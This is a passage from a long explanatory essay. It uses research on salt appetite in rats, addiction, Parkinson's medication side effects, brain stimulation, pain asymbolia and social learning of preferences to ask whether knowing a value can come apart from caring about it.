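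Towards the end of these presentations, more than 80 percent of the rats also made "liking" faces at the lever. The researchers delivered the salt only afterwards, and the rats now licked at it as if it were pleasant. Once the rats' salt balance returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first change, because the rats had been drinking a milder salt solution in their cages while recovering and could have learned from that.

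A learner that relied only on stored values would have behaved differently. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. When the rat meets the lever in the new state, the value is still −2, so the rat should back away. If the lever then appears repeatedly with no salt, each prediction error is positive, because nothing bad happened, and the value gradually rises towards 0. It can't rise above 0 until something good follows the lever, so the rats would at best have become indifferent to it.

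Robinson and Berridge explain the result with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a 2009 paper by Jun Zhang, Berridge and three others. In simplified form, it is:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now, r is what the animal has learned about the reward that goes with the cue, and κ (kappa) stands for the animal's present state. The last term, the discounted value of whatever comes next, is the same as in the formula for the reward prediction error. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. If salt deficiency raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5. With r at −2 and nothing of value to follow, the lever's pull becomes −2 + 5 = 3, so the lever changes from repulsive to attractive in one step.

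The equation describes the jump but can't fully explain it. If the rat's brain added 5 to the value of every cue, the third lever would have gone from 0 to 5 and become attractive too. So κ has to rise for salt in particular, and the rat has to remember that this lever, not the others, goes with a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats must have used a memory of the salty sensation. The rats couldn't have used a memory of how good salt was, because every memory they had of this solution was bad.

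Byrnes's account can explain the experiment in a similar way. One of his thought assessors would keep predicting saltiness when the lever appears, while the innate circuits, which register how much salt the body has, would reverse the value they assign to saltiness.

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity, in the brains of 21 other rats. Rats that were short of salt and also saw the lever had much more Fos than normal rats in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. Salt deficiency without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was large on average but not statistically significant. The pattern fits the idea that a cue and a bodily need combine when the animal meets the cue, although it doesn't prove that dopamine caused the rats to approach.

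### When the animal has to taste the food first

Other experiments seem to show the reverse. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who study how animals choose actions, found that rats often don't adjust their actions to a new need until they have eaten the food in that state. They call this incentive learning. In a 1992 experiment that *Animal emotion* describes, Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before, either protein-rich pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them with the lever without giving them any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had eaten the food while hungry before the test.

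The same thing happens with salt. Dickinson reported in 1986 that rats lacking salt didn't work harder at an action that had earned them salt before, unless they had tasted salt again while deprived of it. So a salt-deprived rat may rush to a lever that signals salt but not perform the action that would get it some.

Robinson and Berridge think the difference comes from the cue. Their lever was a distinctive object that appeared just before the salt, and the brain could make the object itself attractive. An action has no such object attached to it, so to choose one, the rat has to rely on what it knows about the outcome's worth, and it remembers only that the outcome was nasty. Cues and actions can be hard to separate. In a 1968 study, salt deficiency did make rats press more on a lever that had been paired with salt, but rats can see a lever as well as press it, so it may have worked as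 a cue.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, distinguish "wanting" from acting for a goal. They define "wanting" as a general response that a cue elicits, such as approach. An animal that acts for a goal represents what its action will cause and how much that result is worth. "Liking" sets that worth, when the animal eats a food and has an emotional response to it. They report that even the link between hunger and food may depend on experience. Rat pups that had never eaten while hungry didn't look for food the first time they went without it.

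Unlike Balleine's inexperienced rats, the monkeys in the satiety experiments ate the food as their need for it changed, so they had a chance to learn its new value. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* extends incentive learning to mice and links the updating of value to the orbitofrontal cortex, which the monkey experiments also implicated.

A hungry rat that knows which lever brings pellets but does nothing extra to get them may know without caring, or it may not know that pellets are better when one is hungry. Tasting the pellets while hungry would supply both the fact and the motive, so the experiment can't show which was missing. People can also learn such facts from others, so they may need less first-hand experience than rats do. The Dead Sea experiment is clearer because the rats had nothing new to learn from when their behaviour changed.

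### Addiction as "wanting" that outgrows "liking"

Older theories of addiction held that people start taking a drug for the pleasure it gives and keep taking it to avoid the misery of withdrawal. These theories don't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. They also don't explain why people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

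Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation in 1993, the incentive-sensitization theory. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug can sensitise a vulnerable person's dopamine system, so it responds more and more strongly. The change can last for years after the person stops. Since dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", the person feels an increasing pull towards the drug without enjoying it any more than before. The pull is strongest around things associated with the drug, such as a familiar street corner, and stress can increase it further.

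Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory's development since it was proposed in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They intend it to explain only drug use that becomes compulsive. By their figures, 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy drug users in their twenties later quit without help. People who become addicted differ from those who don't in their genes, sex and past stress, among other things.

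Some of the best human evidence concerns alcohol. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory predicts this gap but doesn't require pleasure to disappear. Robinson and Berridge admit that a figure in their 1993 paper showed "liking" going down and misled some readers into thinking that pleasure must disappear.

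In extreme cases, an animal will pursue something it has never liked. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat touched a rod that gave it a mildly painful shock. Most rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the stimulation didn't make shocks any less painful.

A rat's attraction to a cue also doesn't always match how reliably the cue predicts food. Rats are more attracted to a lever that brings food half the time than to one that brings it every time. If "wanting" were just confident expectation, the reliable lever would attract them more. The attraction to unreliable cues may help explain the appeal of gambling.

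In another example, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On some days, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Some part of the brain had clearly learned which button brought the drug, so they may have had some expectation, but what they said they expected was a poor guide to which button they preferred.

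George Koob and his colleagues criticise the theory, arguing that people with addictions mainly take drugs to escape distress and that sensitisation matters most in the early stages. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to feel less bad, but reply that if this were the main cause, relieving distress would cure addiction, which it doesn't. They add that sensitisation can last for years, while withdrawal fades in weeks. Other critics explain addiction as a habit that continues after its purpose has gone. But users often have to find money and a seller under changing conditions, which nobody does by habit.

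Still others argue that people with addictions choose to take drugs, since they can wait for a better moment or stop when the price is high enough. Robinson and Berridge answer that a strong urge distorts choice without abolishing it. They compare it to severe hunger, which a person may resist many times before giving in once. Because a single lapse may restart the addiction, an urge can be disabling without being irresistible.

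Critics most directly challenge the theory's scope. Some investigators say that heroin and similar drugs don't act mainly through dopamine, so the theory can't cover them. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, maintain that it can, though they grant that the answer is controversial. They argue that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by quieting the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. They have an obvious interest in defending their own theory. Still, even if another chemical turned out to matter more for heroin, the drug could increase "wanting" without increasing "liking", a possibility the 1993 paper already allowed for.

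### From "wanting" to caring

The split between "wanting" and "liking" is the most famous of these results, but it is little help in deciding whether a person can know a value without caring about it, because liking something is different from knowing its value. A visitor to a monastery may enjoy the quiet and have no idea why anyone lives there. A monk may also keep a fast devoutly while disliking every hour of it, so caring doesn't require enjoyment either.

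"Wanting" isn't the same as caring about something for its own sake either. Someone who has sincerely decided to give up heroin can still feel a strong pull when he sees a syringe, even though he cares about quitting and may expect little pleasure from the drug. His "wanting" is closer to the stove-checker's urge. Berridge separates incentive salience from ordinary desires, which depend on a person's beliefs about what is good. Those desires can guide plans for years, and they are probably closer to caring about fairness than a rat's rush towards a lever is. Balleine's experiment, in which rats acquired a goal, may therefore be a better model for caring, but it is also the experiment in which knowing and caring are hardest to separate.

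The remaining split is between expecting and "wanting". In the Dead Sea experiment, rats still expected an intensely salty taste from the lever, but within a day they went from avoiding the lever to pursuing it. This couldn't have happened if knowing what the lever signaled had fixed how they felt about it. The result is good evidence that a brain can store a prediction in one place and determine elsewhere, when the prediction is used, how much the predicted thing matters.

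Expecting a taste is much less than knowing a value, though. A rat that expects salt can't explain why salt matters to other rats, and nobody has shown that it could judge an unfamiliar case. Salt is also one of the few things for which animals have evolved a dedicated appetite, with hormones that signal the body's shortage to the brain. The rats' motives reversed because of this appetite, not because of anything they had learned. So the experiment supports the step in the argument from humans that says caring can change while knowledge stays the same. It also gives critics of the first premise an example of the innate source of reward they have in mind.

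It is harder to say whether concern for other people has a switch of this kind. If it does, a drug or a disease should be able to raise or lower an adult's concern quickly, before she has learned anything new about the people around her.

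## Drugs, brain stimulation and disease that change motivation

Treatments for conditions such as stiffness or diabetes sometimes change what a patient wants. These side effects are the nearest human equivalent to the Dead Sea experiment, because the patient's motives change without her learning anything new. But most of the treatments studied act on appetites for money, sex, food or drink, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether concern for other people can change in the same way.

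### Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys dopamine cells, which makes it hard to start and control movements. Patients can take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist such as pramipexole or ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. These two agonists bind especially strongly to a type of dopamine receptor that is common in the lower striatum, where dopamine affects "wanting".

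In its early stages, Parkinson's disease damages the upper striatum, which helps control movement, more than the lower striatum. According to the "overdose" hypothesis, a dose of dopamine medication that restores the upper part therefore overstimulates the lower part. Some patients taking the medication begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The best-known survey of these disorders, the DOMINION study, covered 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a drug manufacturer supported the study, and the researchers chose patients at random from those attending clinic appointments. Interviewers found at least one disorder in 13.6 percent of the patients. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 percent, gambling 5.0 percent, binge eating 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behaviour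 3.5 percent. The overall rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent among the rest.

A single interview misses people who develop a disorder later. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. An estimated 46 percent of the 306 who had no disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The figure was 52 percent for those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12 percent for those who never had, though the 12 percent estimate is imprecise because few patients had never taken one. Larger doses and longer treatment were associated with higher risk.

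Other recent figures vary widely. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found impulse control disorders in 12.7 percent of 613 patients and 1.6 percent of people without Parkinson's. In southern Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients. Part of the variation probably comes from how severe symptoms must be before researchers count them. Stenberg (2016), writing for a group of health professionals and researchers who have Parkinson's, argues that most people on these drugs have some trouble controlling their impulses, but only a minority have enough to count as a disorder.

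The drugs are a more likely cause of these symptoms than the disease. Two studies found that untreated patients had no more of them than healthy people. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* (Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in people who take agonists for restless legs or pituitary disorders, and in some experiments with healthy rodents.

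But the drugs don't determine what a patient pursues. In the DOMINION study, compulsive sexual behaviour was more common among men, and compulsive buying and binge eating were more common among women. These disorders were also more common in the United States than in Canada, which may reflect differences in what was available to patients. The drugs seem to strengthen the pull of things that people have already learned to enjoy or can easily obtain.

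### What patients know while the drug acts

Parkinson's UK's *Impulse control behaviours* includes an account by a patient called Jo, who had always loved leather handbags but used to think carefully about each purchase and keep to a budget. After about three years on ropinirole, she realised that she was buying bags and other things she didn't need on a whim, for the "buzz". She arranged for deliveries to arrive when her husband would be out.

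To hide the parcels, Jo had to predict how her husband would react, so she still had that grade of knowledge. She also recognised that her spending was out of control and told her nurse. She seems more like the father who breaks his promise to stop drinking than like an amoralist. She probably still cared about living within her means, but the urge to buy was stronger.

Many patients with Parkinson's disease connect their impulsive behaviour with their medication. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, surveyed 43 Swedish patients whose impulsive behaviour had started or worsened during treatment. Twenty-four had made this connection themselves, but only 21 had told clinic staff about the behaviour.

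Relatives don't always know more than the patient does. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaires to 42 patients on agonists and to each patient's partner or other carer. The two sets of answers were similar on average, but five patients' answers scored above the threshold for a disorder and only two of their carers' answers did. Three patients' answers indicated compulsive sexual behaviour, and none of their carers' answers did. Staubo and colleagues speculate that the most severely affected patients hide their behaviour. In an earlier Swiss study, carers reported more sexual problems than patients did, so patients probably differ in how much they notice or admit.

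Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed accounts in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*. They interviewed nine British patients whose sexual urges had increased sharply after they developed Parkinson's. None had signs of cognitive impairment. All nine had noticed the change and blamed their medication, and six had tried to reduce or stop the behaviour. One man had tried to abstain only for his wife's sake, which suggests that he still cared about her happiness.

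Six of the nine nevertheless said that their behaviour was in keeping with their own values. One was a man who had taken up nudism and paid for sex in massage parlours, after what he called a "boringly" conventional marriage. He dreaded running into a friend as he left his naturist club, because people would think he was strange. He could still predict what others would condemn, but he no longer seemed to condemn it himself, if he ever had. He is closer than Jo to someone who knows a value without caring about it.

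The drugs may also alter how patients learn from reward and punishment. In experiments, untreated patients learned normally from punishment but poorly from reward, and dopamine agonists reversed the pattern. The formula for the reward prediction error shows how this could make a gambler overvalue a bet. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 half the time and costs 10 the other half, so its average return is zero. If the player's learning rate is 0.5 after a win and 0.1 after a loss, his estimate of the machine's value will settle at about 6.7, because a win then raises the estimate by 0.5 × (10 − 6.7) and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × (10 + 6.7), both about 1.7.

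He would therefore feel drawn to the machine as if it paid well, yet he might still correctly tell a psychologist that it returns nothing on average. An agonist could make his learned value for the machine too high without directly affecting any of his beliefs.

### Stopping the drug

In the study by Corvol and colleagues, the disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking agonists. This fits the idea that the drugs were producing the new motives, although the study was not a randomised experiment. Jo's nurse suggested reducing her ropinirole and eventually stopping it. Jo says the problem was dealt with quite quickly, and that she still likes nice bags.

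Patients don't always recover when doctors reduce or stop the drug. In one trial that Wolfschlag and colleagues review, doctors replaced the agonist with levodopa for 12 weeks. Patients' average impulsivity scores fell, but several patients became more impulsive. Tayim and colleagues interviewed nine patients, all of whom still reported heightened sexual urges, although doctors had reduced or stopped the suspected drug in six of them. The researchers had recruited people with this problem, so those who had fully recovered may have been less likely to take part. Still, lasting urges would fit the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction.

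Of 51 patients at one clinic who had stopped taking agonists, 12 developed a withdrawal syndrome, most often with anxiety. In another group, patients' impulse-control disorders improved after they stopped taking the drugs, but their apathy got worse. Reducing the drug therefore doesn't necessarily return a person to her earlier balance of motives, and it may leave her wanting too little.

### Deep brain stimulation

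In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery that delivers electrical pulses. For Parkinson's disease, they often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small group of cells beneath the thalamus that helps hold back actions. The current can ease tremor and stiffness enough for doctors to lower the patient's drug doses.

Some patients' moods and desires change after deep brain stimulation surgery. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions increased apathy in some patients and heightened sexual behaviour in others. Depression and anxiety may improve or worsen. *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* describes relatives' reports that patients behaved recklessly long after recovering from surgery, with consequences including car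 accidents and marital conflict. It suggests that some patients lose "moral competences" and ignore other people's rights.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to a lack of randomised trials. The smaller studies are mostly reassuring. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing. After the operation, both they and their partners reported that these had become stronger. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation did not significantly change patients' values, as measured by the activities they preferred. In the Swedish survey, behaviour improved in six of the nine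 patients who had received stimulation and worsened in none.

Even when a change is real, it can have several causes. Doctors often reduce dopamine drugs after the operation, and the lower dose could explain both new apathy and relief from compulsive gambling. Parkinson's itself also changes people. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* reviews an Australian study in which the changes were most pronounced when they accompanied the disease's progression, and some carers felt the operation had brought back the person they used to know. A husband who can suddenly walk and drive again may also argue with a wife who has spent ten years doing everything for him.

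Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether the evidence shows that deep brain stimulation changes personality, and called for better trials. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reply that such trials may not settle whether stimulation directly causes the changes. *Mental Side Effects* argues that rating scales, particularly those that rely on patients' views of themselves, miss changes that relatives notice. It adds that disease or drugs could produce similar changes gradually, but that the suddenness of the changes after surgery shocks families.

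Switching the brain stimulator on and off gives the clearest evidence that stimulation has a direct effect, because a patient's disease and marriage stay the same. With the stimulator on, patients decide more impulsively when their options conflict, whether or not they have taken their medication. Stimulation can therefore change how a person chooses, but she may still care about others as much as before and just have less time to consider what she cares about before deciding.

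*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that a change in personality may be an unwanted side effect of stimulation in Parkinson's disease but an essential part of recovery from obsessive-compulsive disorder. If stimulation relieved the stove-checker of his urge, he could act more in line with what he already cared about.

### Apathy and loss of self-activation

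Damage to the basal ganglia can leave a person with very little drive. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* summarises several forms of apathy distinguished by the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois. Emotional apathy is linked to damage to the orbital and medial frontal cortex or the lower striatum. In cognitive apathy, a person has trouble planning, usually because of damage to the side of the frontal lobes or the upper caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum.

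In auto-activation deficit, a person no longer starts things on her own. She may stay in the same chair all day without speaking, and her emotional reactions are weak and short-lived, according to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*. The usual cause is damage to the inner part of the pallidum on both sides of the brain. Her intellect may be largely intact. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes that she can recover some of her activity for a while if someone prompts her. So she still has at least some of what she needs to act, although she doesn't use it unprompted.

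*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient with this loss of self-activation whose thinking and motivation recovered separately. This is better evidence for a dissociation between the two than a single test score, because it compares the same person at different times.

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied another patient who had become profoundly apathetic after small injuries on both sides of the basal ganglia. The damage was mostly in areas of the pallidum that connect with the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex, the region that surgeons damaged in EVR. Rewards had little influence on the patient's decisions, which the researchers measured using eye movements. Dopamine treatment restored that influence. A drug can't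 supply the information that a reward is worth having, so the patient probably didn't lack that information.

Inactivity can have more than one cause. In *Exploration Deficits*, people with frontotemporal dementia explored a room less than expected, even when it contained their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. *Exploration Deficits* suggests that these patients may no longer value such things, or may value them but be unable to turn that into action. A person with the second problem might still care about her children but do nothing for them unless someone told her to.

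Apathy in Parkinson's patients often follows a reduction in dopamine treatment, but *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports that it also occurs in patients taking enough medication, and can occur alongside an impulse-control disorder. Apathy therefore isn't simply the opposite of compulsion. A man may gamble with great energy and show no interest in anything else. In that respect he resembles Stocker's bitter politician more than the grieving Eve.

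### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a hormone that the gut releases after meals. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and they reduce appetite partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some people who took them for their weight said they also craved alcohol less, so researchers began to test the drugs on people with alcohol use disorder.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that participants taking semaglutide lost about 5 percent of their weight, while the placebo group's weight stayed about the same. Semaglutide had no significant effect on depression scores, so there was no sign that it worked by lowering people's mood in general. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a 2026 review, reports that low doses of semaglutide also reduced weekly alcohol craving, the amount people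 drank in a laboratory test, and the number of drinks they had on days when they drank.

The same review says that dulaglutide, a related drug, reduced drinking more than a placebo did. In people taking exenatide, the lower striatum responded less to alcohol cues, and they had fewer heavy drinking days, particularly if they were obese. These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, another 2026 review, counts only three published randomised trials and notes that 58 of the 127 people in the exenatide trial completed it. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists several more trials, including a completed one of semaglutide tablets with 135 participants.

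The alcohol results are better evidence about motivation than weight loss is, since people may eat less simply because they feel full or sick. Even so, the alcohol results probably reflect a loss of "wanting" more than a loss of caring. The people in the exenatide trial were seeking treatment, so they presumably already cared about stopping. If a drug weakens the pull of alcohol, it makes it easier for them to do what they already cared about doing.

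### Pain without distress

Pain usually includes a sensation, such as a sharp prick in the thumb, and an urge to make it stop. *Pain suffering and the self* describes pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, as feeling pain without caring about it or being motivated to avoid it.

The physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel reported the classic case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp objects from dull ones all over her body, but when they pricked, pinched or hit her, she reacted weakly or not at all and never tried to get away. She had trouble with language, so it is hard to know how well she understood what was happening.

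In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six patients who could tell when a stimulus was painful but did not pull away, and who showed either no emotion or the wrong one. They didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five ignored spoken threats. They were not worried about their condition and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

Patients with pain asymbolia are a more precise example than Jo or the apathetic patients, because they stopped caring about one particular thing, pain, which nearly everyone minds. They had also minded it all their lives until then. Unlike the historian of monasteries, who has only read about the fasts, a person with asymbolia can presumably remember snatching her hand from a hot pan, so she should be able to explain why other people hate being burned.

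But her knowledge may not be fully intact. A person who can't learn to avoid injury may have lost some understanding of what pain signals, and so resemble the tone-deaf scholar. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, Schilder and Stengel's patient couldn't recognise that a painful stimulus was unpleasant. If she failed to recognise the unpleasantness, and not just to feel it, then both her knowledge and her concern were impaired.

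The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage disconnects an area that processes touch from the amygdala, so the brain registers the injury but doesn't respond to it emotionally. This resembles Damasio's explanation of EVR. It is less clear how it would fit Byrnes's account, in which innate circuits receive their own sensory input. If pain signals reach the brainstem directly, as taste signals do, a patient with damage only to her cortex should still recoil from a pinprick. Perhaps the adult brainstem needs the cortex to produce a full reaction, or perhaps the damage in these patients extended beyond the cortex.

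Researchers also dispute which brain damage causes asymbolia. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody has replicated Berthier's finding that it results from damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Berthier's patients had recently had strokes, and their damage often extended into neighbouring areas. The patient in the paper had lost much of the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides and was still distressed by pain. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, nevertheless reports that damage to the anterior cingulate can make pain less distressing while leaving people able to locate and describe it.

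Only about 30 cases of asymbolia have appeared in the medical literature, although *Pain asymbolia* suggests that doctors may overlook others. With so few cases, the observation that a person can recognise pain without minding it is more reliable than any theory about which part of the brain is responsible.

### Whether knowledge stayed the same

Few of these studies tested knowledge carefully before and after the change. Tayim's team checked that their patients were not cognitively impaired, but a person can pass a memory test even if his beliefs about what his wife will tolerate have changed. The trials of GLP-1 drugs measured drinks, cravings and weight. Researchers who study personality after brain stimulation mostly ask patients and relatives for ratings. A rating that someone has become "less considerate" can't show whether he stopped noticing other people's feelings or stopped caring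 about them.

Desires can also distort beliefs. In motivated reasoning, a person accepts weak evidence for a conclusion she would like to be true and demands strong evidence against it. Someone with a new urge to shop may persuade herself that her husband won't mind, or that the bags will keep their value. The drug would then have changed her beliefs, but only by changing what she wanted. The man who took up nudism called it "harmless", but he was interviewed only afterwards, so it is unclear whether he had always thought so or came to think so because he enjoyed it.

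Motivated reasoning can also make the separation between knowing and caring look larger than it was. An ashamed patient may later insist that he always knew his behaviour was wrong, because that sounds better than admitting he had thought it was fine. Tayim and colleagues found that patients who blamed themselves tended to feel bad about their behaviour, while those who blamed something external tended to feel neutral about it. Blaming the drug is therefore comforting, which gives patients a reason to believe that explanation whether or not it is the whole truth.

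Patients' behavior at the time is better evidence than their later accounts. Jo timed her deliveries carefully, which shows that her beliefs about her husband were still accurate enough to act on. For a stronger test, researchers could ask patients before treatment to state the odds of a bet, predict how their partners would react to a large loss and judge some unfamiliar cases, and then offer them a chance to make a sacrifice for a stranger that no one would see. They could repeat this while the patients were taking the drug and again after they had stopped. The alcohol trials would be a good place to start, because their participants are already randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

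## Whether understanding other people's values leads to adopting them

Drugs and injuries can change what a person cares about without teaching her anything. Healthy people often seem to change through getting to know someone whose values differ from theirs. A student who shares a flat with vegetarians learns why they avoid meat, and a year later she may have given it up too. If understanding a value usually led people to adopt it, a historian who understands monks' values without sharing them would be unusual, and the gap between knowing and caring would tend to close with time.

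### Learning how patient someone else is

The most precise experiments on this question use money. People value a payment less if they have to wait for it, and a short formula describes how much less:

V = M / (1 + kD)

M is the amount, D is the delay in days, and V is what the payment is worth to the person now. The discount rate, k, is higher in impatient people. Someone with a k of 0.01 treats £20 in fifty days as worth about £13 today, so she would turn down £10 now and wait. Someone with a k of 0.1 treats it as worth about £3 and would take the £10.

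In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) estimated 27 people's discount rates from their choices, then asked them to choose on behalf of a partner. After each choice, participants learned what the partner had picked. They thought the partner was a person in the next room, but it was a program with a discount rate about ten times higher or lower than their own. They soon predicted its choices well. When they chose for themselves again, their discount rates had moved towards the partner's by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average.

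A wish to fit in doesn't easily explain this, because people shifted in much the same way when told they were choosing for a computer. In another version, participants saw the same offers as dots on a graph and learned which side of an invisible line each dot fell on. This didn't require them to think about anyone's preferences, and their discount rates didn't change. Garvert and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change only if they simulate their partner's. But finding a shift in one group and none in another is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups directly.

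The team then scanned another 27 people while they learned about a second partner. One partner was more patient than the participant and the other less. Participants' own patience moved towards the first partner's during training, then back the other way as they learned about the second. Their estimate of the first partner's patience also drifted towards the second's. People gain nothing by misremembering one stranger as more like another, so this drift looks more like interference than conformity, as when learning Spanish makes someone's Italian worse.

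The scans fit this reading. A brain region usually responds less when it has just performed the same computation, so a weaker response suggests that two computations share neurons. In the medial prefrontal cortex, this overlap between valuing an offer for oneself and valuing it for the second partner grew as people learned. People whose overlap grew more also tended to shift their own values more, with a correlation of 0.54. The shift was also larger in people whose striatum responded more strongly when the partner made a choice they wouldn't have made, though that response did not pass the usual correction for testing the whole brain. If the same neurons compute what an offer is worth to oneself and to others, learning someone else's values could alter one's own as a side effect.

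### Repeating the result with risk and fairness

The effect has held up only in part. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) repeated the patience task with 48 people in Oxford and 98 at another university. Both groups moved towards patient partners, the Oxford group by 0.62 standard deviations and the larger group by 0.37. The Oxford group also moved slightly towards impatient partners, but the larger group didn't do so reliably. Only 40 percent of those asked in the larger group had believed the partners were real, but they shifted about as much as those who doubted it. Twelve autistic adults shifted about as much as 12 matched participants, but a moderate difference could go undetected in groups that small.

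People's attitudes to risk can shift in a similar way. Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent’s risk-preferences*, scanned 24 people who chose between a sure $10 and a gamble, and who also watched and predicted someone else's choices. Their willingness to gamble moved towards that of the person they watched. The caudate nucleus's representation of risk changed too, but the brain's representation of a gamble's average payoff did not. So participants seem to have given risk a different weight without changing their estimate of the average payoff.

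In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of shift in 40 people and again in a preregistered replication with 61. Participants moved towards both cautious and adventurous strangers, but much more towards the cautious ones. For each extra unit of distance between participant and stranger, participants shifted on average a further 0.45 units towards a cautious stranger, compared with 0.07 towards an adventurous one. How well participants predicted a stranger's choices was unrelated to how far they moved towards him.

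*Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper difference between knowing other people's preferences and being influenced by them. The study tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. These patients learned other people's preferences slightly less accurately than healthy participants, yet impatient partners influenced them more. The researchers traced the stronger influence to damage in the upper part of the region, which perhaps normally helps to keep other people's preferences separate from one's own.

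Patience and caution are closer to tastes than to moral values. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* comes closer to morality. People learned how a "teacher" responded to unequal splits of money, and their own willingness to punish unequal splits became more like the teacher's, including when the split favoured them. Someone who gives up money because she received too much is making a small sacrifice for fairness. But in all these experiments, participants made their later choices soon after the learning, so the results give little evidence about whether the influence would last a month.

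### Concern for a person and concern for her values

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career studying whether people help others for the other person's sake. In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched what they thought was a live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. They had first read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either like theirs or unlike them. Among the women who were free to leave after seeing only two of the ten rounds of shocks, ten of the 11 who thought Elaine was like them offered to take her place, compared with two of the 11 who thought she wasn't.

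Batson argued that the first group acted from concern for Elaine, since they could have ended their own discomfort by leaving. The women also cared more about someone whose values they already shared, which suggests that shared values can increase concern.

In later experiments, Batson asked some people to imagine how a person in trouble felt and others to stay detached. Those who imagined the person's feelings reported more concern. In 2020, William McAuliffe and his colleagues combined many studies of this kind and found that telling people to stay detached lowered their concern below its usual level, while telling them to imagine the person's feelings didn't reliably raise it. Most people apparently consider a sufferer's feelings without being asked, whereas psychopaths tend to do so only when a task requires it.

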